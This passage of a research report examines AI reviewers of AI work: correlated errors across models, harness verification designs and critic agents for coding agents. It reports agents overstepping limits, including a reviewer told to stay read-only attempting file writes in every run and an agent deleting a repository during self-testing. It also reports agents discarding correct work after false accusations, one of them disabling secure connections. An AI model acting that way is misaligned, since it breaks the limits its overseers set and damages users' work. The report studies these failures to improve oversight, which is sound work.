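| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

In the table, Claude was the better reviewer for both workers. Its review helped GPT-5.5 more than GPT-5.5's own review did. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three failing ones but broke 13 working ones. Having a different model as the reviewer was therefore not what mattered most, since only one of the two cross-model pairs beat its same-model pair.

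Averaging over the two workers controls for differences in the models' ability, because each model then writes once and reviews once in both conditions. Cross-model review averages 86.2% and same-model review 87.9%, so the experiment shows no sign of a general benefit from changing models. However, the reviewers rewrote the programs themselves, so these scores reflect skill at fixing errors as well as finding them.

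The pairing that gained most, Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, was also poor value. It solved 89.7% of problems at a cost of $0.44 per problem, while Claude working alone solved 91.4% at $0.23 per problem.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer adds less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 40% of the errors the first missed, so only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all errors go undetected. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second finds nothing new and 40% still go undetected.

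Real pairs fall somewhere between. For miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones,

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ·√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)·*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for cases in which two models accept the same false claim. When both miss rates are 40%, the formula reduces to 16% + 24% × ρ.

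In Song's first run, 65 of the 150 errors (43.3%) were missed by both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If each model had missed errors at the same rate but independently of the other, the expected share would have been 35.9%. The counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses.

Two reviewers' misses can be positively correlated even if the models share no training, because some errors are harder to detect whichever developer's model reviews them. Suppose that half of the errors are easy, with each reviewer missing 10% of them, and half are hard, with each missing 70%. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each half, 25% of all errors escape both reviewers, giving a correlation of 0.375.

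### N-version programming

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

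Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile based on radar data. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-three of the versions were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when a computer rounds its numbers. Versions from different universities also failed together, which is evidence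 against a common teacher or course as the explanation.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that shared faults may be the ones most likely to survive testing. They concluded that reliability estimates based on independence could be too high, not that N-version programming never works. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they called the statistical independence of failures one aspect of the method.

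Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where they needed the smallest circle containing them.

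Using a different agent system did little to prevent identical failures. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of this gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. Voting cannot remove a failure that two of the three programs share.

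### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

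More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, being from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the worker's would treat a shared mistake as confirmation.

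Some of the agreement between models probably comes from the questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was especially tempting. Reviewers of code or reports do not choose from a fixed list, so these rates do not apply directly to them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what similarity does to a model's verdicts. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so they corrected for this:

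similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A reviewer from another developer can therefore still be lenient if it makes similar mistakes. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers also rose with capability.

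### Error correlations measured in 2026

Newer work has measured the correlation ρ directly and compared models from the same family with models from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on benchmark questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true and used a probe, a simple trained classifier, to read each verdict from the model's internal activity.

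The last column of the table applies the two-reviewer formula to these correlations, assuming each reviewer misses 40% of errors. It shows how much the share of errors that both reviewers miss falls when the second reviewer comes from another model family.

| Source and task | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | Drop in shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.7 points |
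| Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.5 points |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 | 4.6 points |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.4 points |

Errors are less correlated across model families in every row, but the benefit is modest. Using a more accurate second reviewer can easily reduce missed errors more. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, with a correlation of 0.36. Replacing one with a reviewer that misses 30% cuts the share of errors missed by both from 24.6% to 20.1%, nearly twice the reduction from lowering the correlation to 0.26.

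Gorbett and colleagues found the same thing. The two models in a pair both accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs.

Correlation also limits what larger panels can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and counted disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

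effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)·ρ)

The panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and at this correlation between judges, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Differences in item difficulty, measured by disagreement among human annotators, explained only a small part of the shortfall from independent voting, though the items that are hard for models may not be the ones people disagree on.

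### Evidence for choosing a different model

Some results are more favorable to cross-model review. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* covers 37 open models and nine benchmarks, and defines the gain from a reviewer as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the worker's accuracy. The gain was largest when the reviewer and worker came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when models checked their own answers. It also fell as the worker's and reviewer's answers became more alike. Compared with weaker models, stronger ones accepted wrong answers from their own family more often and those from other families slightly less often. However, the averages mix workers of different strengths, and a weak worker gives a reviewer more wrong answers to reject.

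*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that strong models can make quite different errors. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 checked agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. By comparison, two reviewers that each misjudge a fifth of items would share 11% of their combined errors if they erred independently, and 32% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. The models also tended to make different kinds of errors. On coding tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory.

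Whether two models belong to the same family is a poor guide to how similar their errors are. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Using a Gemma model as the auditor did not reduce the share of wrong verdicts that the auditor approved. Pairing the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen auditor produced the largest improvement over the larger model judging alone, 10.0 points. Of the six setups tested, this pair's errors were the least similar to the lone judge's. The setup with the most similar errors gained only 3.0 points. Six setups are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest choosing a reviewer by comparing its errors with the worker's on a sample of tasks with known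 answers.

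## Seventeen ways to check a coding agent's work

The reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment could read a program but not run it. Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can edit files and run commands, and a reviewer can test the work there too. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of such a reviewer with thirteen ways of getting an agent to check its own work.

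The separate reviewer improved results more than self-checking did on one coding benchmark, and on the other it did about as well as the best self-checks at roughly two thirds of the cost. None of the seventeen designs made fresh attempts at the task instead, so the study doesn't show whether a reviewer is the best use of extra computation.

### Where a harness can add checks

A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything except the model, including the tools, the context, the safety controls and the loop that calls the model. The harness controls what enters the context and when the work counts as finished, so a developer can add checks there without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues sort these checks into four layers.

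Initial instructions tell the agent to run its finished work instead of just rereading it. One design puts them in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and another adds them to the user's request.

In the three reminder designs, the harness prompts the agent during its work to run its changes, either after each edit or every third turn, up to four times. Without reminders, only 6.2% to 13.6% of the agents' editing turns, depending on the model, were followed by a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

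When the agent tries to finish, the harness at each of the eight completion gates sends it a message, and the agent continues in the same context. Depending on the gate, the message is a request to reread the changes, a request to run them, or a rejection of the work. The rejection reads "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete", but no verification pass takes place, and every agent that reaches such a gate gets this message whether its work is right or wrong. Two of the eight gates also send their message after 80% of the time limit if the agent has not stopped.

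In independent review, a reviewer agent checks the work in a fresh session, and the harness returns the reviewer's findings to the worker. Zhang and colleagues call the reviewer the critic.

### How the critic works

The critic gets the task, the worker's changes and access to the live sandbox. It first lists the task's requirements and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The list must include the place where a solution that looks right is most likely to be wrong. The critic then tests each requirement by running the finished work, and calculates the expected result itself instead of relying on the worker's code.

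The critic can approve the work only if its tests show that the work meets the requirements. If the critic objects, the worker receives the unmet requirements and revises the work. The harness accepts the next version without another review.

The four designs differ in what the critic sees and how it checks the work. The critic sees either only the changes or both the changes and the whole trajectory. A task-first critic builds its checklist from the task alone, while a claim-guided critic also looks for the worker's assumptions and claims and tries to disprove them.

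The critic may create temporary test files but may not change the work. Its prompt states this rule, but a prompt alone does not enforce it. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a pilot that ran OpenAI's Codex as a read-only reviewer five times. Codex tried to write files in every run, and the tools blocked each attempt.

### Models and tasks

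The seven workers were Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $5.37 for the two Max models. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash was cheaper, at $0.30.

Terminal-Bench tests how well agents complete tasks on a command line. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a computing environment and a test script. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Zhang and colleagues used version 2.1, which repairs those defects. SWE-bench Verified is a curated set of 500 SWE-bench issues from open-source Python projects, and the agents cannot see its tests.

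Zhang and colleagues used small task sets, with 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. They chose the tasks partly by how often unaided agents solved them, to leave room for both gains and losses. They planned to run each task three times per model and design. Most scores differ by multiples of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that about 28 and 29 tasks, respectively, counted toward the scores. One more solved run therefore raises a model's score by more than a point.

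Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark, VisualBench, with 18 tasks such as making a playable game or an interactive 3D scene. Raters from an internal company team compared each result with one the same model had produced without added checks, and they did not know which was which.

### Gains and costs

Without added checks, the agents solved 55.1% of Terminal-Bench runs and 70.9% of SWE-bench Verified runs on average. The table shows the average change in percentage points for each design. The model receives "system" text as coming from the developer and "user" text as coming from the user. "Automated" messages are labeled as automatic.

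| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, system | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Instructions, user | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Periodic reminder, system | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| Reminder after edits, system | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Reminder after edits, user | +5.4 | −0.3 |
| Gate: reread changes, automated | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Gate: run and check, automated | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Gate: run and check, system | +4.5 | +1.5 |
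| Gate: reject, automated | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Gate: reject, user | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| Gate: recheck, user | +4.1 | −0.3 |
| Gate: recheck, user, early | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| Gate: reject, user, early | +6.0 | +6.2 |
| Critic: claim-guided, changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Critic: task-first, changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Critic: claim-guided, trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Critic: task-first, trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |

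The next table shows gains alongside costs, with costs given as multiples of the unaided agent's cost. The critic's cost includes its own calls and the worker's revisions.

| Type of check | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
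| Early recheck gate | 4.8 | 1.13× | 4.1 | 1.20× |
| Rejection gates | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

Rejection gates are expensive because they make the main agent do a lot more work. After a rejection sent in the user's name, the median agent took another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread its changes. The critic costs less because its tokens are cheap and the main agent resumes only if the critic objects.

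The total cost with the critic on SWE-bench Verified, 1.00 times the baseline, looks too low. The critic starts after the worker has finished, so it cannot make the first pass cheaper. The result suggests that the first passes in those runs happened to be cheap and that the true cost is somewhat higher.

Self-testing can also damage good work. On a task to deploy a website from a code repository, Qwen3.7-Max followed the initial instruction to test its work, but it deleted the repository to prepare another test and lost part of the setup. On the same task, Kimi-K2.7-Code added test content to the site in response to an early recheck and left it there. Both runs failed, while the unaided runs that Zhang and colleagues compared them with passed.

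### How much the results vary

On Terminal-Bench, 24 of the 28 combinations of worker and critic design improved on the unaided agent, and one did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, 21 improved and four did worse, but much of the average gain came from Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 13.8 to 20.7 points. Without Kimi, the critic designs gained 1.9 to 4.8 points on average, and the rejection gates gained 4.8 to 6.7. The critic's slight lead in accuracy on this benchmark therefore depends on Kimi, but its cost advantage does not.

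Chance also affects the scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Zhang and colleagues' averages are steadier because each covers nearly 600 runs (seven models, about 28 tasks and three runs of each). If every run had the same chance of success, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. Differences in task difficulty make the true figure somewhat smaller. A gain of 9.5 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 2 or 3 points between two designs could be.

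Averaging over all the designs in a layer gives a more reliable comparison. On Terminal-Bench, the four critic designs gained an average of 7.7 points and the eight gates gained 3.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the critics averaged 5.4 and the gates 2.6, but the three rejection gates alone averaged 5.2.

Some of the gains may also reflect a baseline that scored low by chance. MiniMax-M2.5 improved under all seventeen designs on SWE-bench Verified, as did both Qwen models on Terminal-Bench. Nearly all the designs share a baseline, so a low baseline score would inflate their gains without changing their ranking.

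On VisualBench, net preference is the share of comparisons that a design won minus the share it lost. The four critic designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8 points. The instructions and the reminders each scored −3.2, and the early recheck scored +2.7. Much of the critic designs' lead again comes from Qwen3.8-Max, with which they scored +71.1 to +92.0. Without that model, they average between +3.6 and +12.7, still better than the other layers.

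### One repair, step by step

The regex-log task asks for a search pattern that finds the last date in each log line containing an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern, tested it and reported that it worked. A task-first critic that saw only the changes then took over:

1. The critic made up a log line in which the date comes before the address: "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1".
2. It ran the worker's pattern on this line. The pattern found nothing, although it should have returned the date.
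3. The critic marked seven of its eight checks as met, rejected the work and explained that the pattern failed when the date came first.
4. The worker rewrote the pattern, but the new version also failed on such lines.
5. After about ten more turns of debugging, the worker found a version that handled them and saved it. The benchmark's tests passed.

In an unaided run, the same model wrote a pattern that passed all 39 of the model's own final tests but failed the benchmark's tests. The agent had assumed that the address comes first and wrote its tests on the same assumption.

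However, in another run, MiniMax-M2.5 found this flaw without a critic. After receiving the uninformative rejection message, it wrote 26 more tests, and its pattern passed them all. It then tried an input with a date before an address, noticed the problem and fixed it. Finding this error therefore did not require a fresh session, though the critic gave the worker a specific failure to fix.

A second case shows why access to the sandbox matters. Qwen3.7-Max had translated a COBOL program into Python and tested it on valid and invalid transactions. The critic ran both programs on a transaction that took an account balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version left out, which made its accounts file one byte too long. The worker reproduced the error, fixed it and passed.

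Review also takes time. In a third case, the critic correctly found that a program did not finish cleaning up after a user canceled it, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the worker could fix the bug.

### Showing the critic the trajectory

Song suspected that the worker's reasoning would anchor a reviewer. If so, critics that saw the trajectory should have done worse than those that didn't, but the results differ by benchmark. The table shows final accuracy because the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes had a separate Terminal-Bench baseline of 56.8%.

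| Critic | Terminal-Bench, changes | Terminal-Bench, trajectory | SWE-bench Verified, changes | SWE-bench Verified, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-guided | 62.7% | 63.5% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Task-first | 62.0% | 64.6% | 77.5% | 74.9% |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. On Terminal-Bench, a trajectory may contain useful information that a list of file changes lacks, such as which services the worker started. The critic's prompt also included a warning not to trust the worker's reasoning, which may have limited any anchoring.

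On VisualBench, critics that saw only the changes scored 21.2 points, while critics that also saw the worker's trajectory scored 13.2. When the harness required critics to look at the rendered result, the scores rose to 23.8 and 21.6, respectively. Without that requirement, the critics with the trajectory may have relied too much on the worker's account instead of looking at the result themselves.

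Showing the critic the trajectory raised its cost by 29% to 43% on the coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing only the task and the changes by default, which seems reasonable because the differences in accuracy were small and inconsistent.

### More rounds or more critics

Zhang and colleagues also extended the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes in two ways. The first adds more rounds of review. After the worker revises the work, a critic receives the previous checklist, reviews the work again and must retest the failed items. The second adds more critics. Several copies of Qwen3.7-Plus review the same version without seeing one another's findings, and the worker then gets all the objections together and revises once.

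| Review on Terminal-Bench | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Most of the average gain from extra rounds came from the second, and two further rounds added only 0.5 points. The effect of a second round varied widely between workers, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

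Four critics nearly matched four rounds and cost 19% less. The critics' calls cost about $0.14 per run in both setups, so the saving came from the worker. It cost $0.48 per run with four critics and $0.63 with four rounds, because each new round could require more work from it.

A panel of critics can also increase false rejections, because a single objection sends the work back. If four critics each independently reject 10% of correct work, the panel rejects 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of it. Copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, which would lower this rate but also limit how many new errors the extra critics find.

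### How far to trust a critic's tests

A critic that writes its own tests can reject correct work if the tests are too strict, or approve faulty work if they are too lenient. Zhang and colleagues do not report the critic's detection rate or false-rejection rate. In their best Terminal-Bench result, 44.9% of unaided runs failed, and accuracy rose by 9.5 points with the critic. If the first versions were as good as the baseline, the process repaired at least 21% of failures (9.5 ÷ 44.9).

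*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of generated tests on patches written by GPT-5.4. The system kept a test only if it failed on the original code, which shows that the test detects some missing behavior. Patches that still failed the test were defective 82% of the time, and patches that passed were correct only 30% of the time. Since 74% of the 121 patches were defective and 26% were correct, neither result seems to have added much to the base rates.

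In one example, a patch passed a generated test that covered part of the required behavior, but failed the benchmark's official tests. The full system caught 76% of defective patches and wrongly rejected 66% of correct ones. Most false rejections came from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which judged the cases that automatic checks had not settled. A stronger critic that can refine its own tests may do better.

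Guo and colleagues also gave six reviewers the results of the official tests. Five of the reviewers caught more defects and wrongly rejected fewer correct patches than they had without the results, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. Even with the results, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the correct patches. The official tests also define which patches count as correct, so the experiment only shows that most reviewers can use a reliable test result when given one.

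False-rejection rates also depend on the answer key. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models judged short programs, explained any fault and proposed a fix. They rejected 20.3% of correct programs under the benchmarks' original scoring. The rate was 5.9% after Farrag excluded faulty items and checked disputed ones against the written requirements, and 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program and proposed a fix, the fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

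SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. A critic that works from the task description cannot find a failure that depends on a requirement the description leaves out. Some of the errors that remained after review may therefore be errors in the benchmark.

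Reviewing finished work does not always help. In *Vestrum* (2026), which describes a method for learning where a harness should place its checks, an auditor rewrote 82 of 120 finished answers on a memory benchmark, fixing 5 and breaking 9. It worked better to check each note against its source as the agent wrote it, which repaired 17 of the 18 notes examined during development. Answers drawn from memory may also be harder to test than a program that the critic can run.

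### Independence or extra computation

On Terminal-Bench, making the agent do more work through rejection gates cost more than using the critic and gained less on average. But the gates are an imperfect test of extra computation because they also reject correct work. After receiving a user rejection, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of runs.

The early recheck gate is a fairer comparison because it prompts the agent to test its work without stating that something is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, it cost 1.13 times the baseline and gained 4.8 points, while the critic cost 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline and gained 5.9 to 9.5 points. The critic therefore gained more at a similar cost, though chance could explain the smaller of these leads.

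None of the designs spent an equal budget on fresh attempts, which would also require a way to choose among the results. The money spent on a single critic would not pay for a second attempt at every task. But a run with four rounds of review costs $0.77, about twice as much as an unaided run if a run with one round costs 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline, so a developer could run the agent twice for the same money.

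Results from another harness are less favorable to review. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), adding a verifier raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.2 points, while agent calls per task rose from 1.1 to 2.3. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the verifier added 8.4 points with about a third more calls. Searching over several candidate solutions used 5.7 calls per task on SWE-bench Verified and lowered the score by 1.6 points.

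Zhang and colleagues' design also cannot show whether the critic's lead comes from its fresh session, because the critic was always a different model from the worker. Two workers came from the critic's model family, Qwen. Averaged over the four critic designs, these two gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.6 on SWE-bench Verified, while the other workers gained 5.7 and 6.5. These results give no consistent sign that a critic from another family works better.

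The critic's ability to run tests may explain why it helped more than reviewers that only read code. It doesn't explain why the critic beat self-checking, because the workers had the same sandbox. The critic also had a much more demanding prompt, which required it to list every requirement and test each one, while the self-check messages included only general instructions to test. Giving the worker the critic's full instructions in the worker's original context would show how much of the gain comes from the prompt alone.

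## What happens after a rejection in mathematical problem solving

Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose with a critic, but not how often the critic's rejections were right or how the workers responded to them. Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer make this easier to study, because a program can check the answers from before and after review against an answer key. Experiments with such problems show that a reviewer can find most of the errors and still barely raise accuracy, because finding an error and fixing it are separate steps.

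### One set of answers, three reviewers

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempt 100 olympiad problems once each. This worker model got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same 100 solutions, so luck in the worker's first attempts cannot explain differences between the reviewers. The reviewers were the worker's own model, in a separate call; gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI; and Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model that could solve almost none of the problems.

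Each reviewer received the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, the worker received its solution and the critique, and revised the solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Worker's own model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 58% |
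| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | 52% |

The self-reviewer had the highest detection rate, but its 6-point gain was not significant (p = 0.146), while the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was significant (p = 0.0005). The two final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.238), so the experiment doesn't establish that gpt-oss-20b is the better choice for accuracy.

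The difference in false rejections is much clearer. The self-reviewer rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected none that the self-reviewer accepted. Other studies have found the opposite, that models are lenient toward their own work. Some long solutions may have looked incomplete because their beginnings were missing, but all three reviewers saw the same shortened text.

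The self-reviewer's critiques could sound convincing. It rejected one correct answer, 17, with an argument about circles through three points that did not follow from the solution, and the worker changed the answer to 7. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite mistake when it praised a solution that gave 6, restating the reasoning in fluent prose, although the correct answer was 133.

A provider's limit cut off 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. The model's true detection and false-rejection rates may therefore both be higher than measured. The design also can't show whether gpt-oss-20b rejected more accurately because it comes from another model family, because it is better at these problems, or because it used more tokens.

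### Every rejection classified

A rejection can have five outcomes, depending on whether the original answer was right and what the worker did next. A rejection counts as "ignored" if the revised answer is the same as the original, even if the worker considered the critique.

| Outcome | Worker's own model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair (wrong to right) | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Miscorrection (wrong to another wrong answer) | 23 | 12 | 0 |
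| Ignored, answer wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Damage (right to wrong) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored, answer right | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |

These counts supply all five numbers in the accuracy identity. Both reviewers started from *a* = 52%.

| | Worker's own model | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *r* | 41/48 = 85% | 27/48 = 56% |
| Repair after a correct rejection, *p* | 9/41 = 22% | 12/27 = 44% |
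| False-rejection rate, *f* | 18/52 = 35% | 1/52 = 2% |
| Damage after a false rejection, *d* | 3/18 = 17% | 0/1 = 0% |
| Final accuracy | 52 + 9 − 3 = 58% | 52 + 12 − 0 = 64% |

The self-reviewer found 14 more errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but its critiques led to three fewer repairs. If it had found all 48 errors and the worker had still repaired 22% of them, the worker would have made only one or two more repairs. If the worker had instead repaired every wrong answer that the self-reviewer rejected, it would have made 32 more.

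Tanveer concludes that a more capable reviewer mainly helps by rejecting correct answers less often, and that its effect on the quality of repairs is less certain. When the worker changed an answer, the new answer was correct in 9 of 35 cases after self-review and in 12 of 24 after review by gpt-oss-20b, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.096). The self-review figure falls to 9 of 32 without the three damaged answers, which the worker could not have repaired.

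The two reviewers also rejected different sets of wrong answers. If gpt-oss-20b mostly rejected answers to problems it could solve, its critiques could have contained the right method or even the right answer. In that case, better detection and better repair would both come from its ability to solve the problems.

### When the worker ignores a bad critique

Of the self-reviewer's 59 rejections, 18 were wrong. Only 3 of these led to damage, because the worker kept its answer in the other 15 cases. Tanveer calls this tendency to keep an answer "revision inertia". Had the worker changed all 18 answers, accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below the 52% it reached without review.

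All three right answers that the worker changed became wrong. Each problem has only one right number, so any change to a right answer makes it wrong, and this result is therefore not extra evidence against the critiques.

The worker changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that the self-reviewer rejected (78%), but only 3 of the 18 right answers it rejected (17%). One likely reason is that a worker that redoes a problem is more likely to reach the same answer again if that answer was right. If so, the critiques may have worked partly by prompting the worker to recalculate.

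The system depended on the worker keeping right answers that the self-reviewer rejected. If the measured rates held for other workers, self-review would help any worker with an accuracy below about 76%. If the worker had changed every right answer that was rejected, this break-even accuracy would have been about 35%.

Other agents give in much more easily. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models work that was known to be correct, or had them produce it, and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could not reach the systems holding the facts that would disprove the accusation, so the best response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60.1% of runs. One agent removed a website's security certificate setting even though it had recognized that this would disable secure connections.

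A worker can check a critique of a calculation by redoing the calculation, but the agents in Mao and colleagues' study had no such check. A worker's tendency to keep its answer may therefore protect correct work least where critiques are hardest to check. A reviewer that seemed harmless with one worker may damage the correct work of another, so a developer who replaces the worker should measure the damage again.

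### A precise reviewer in a less accurate system

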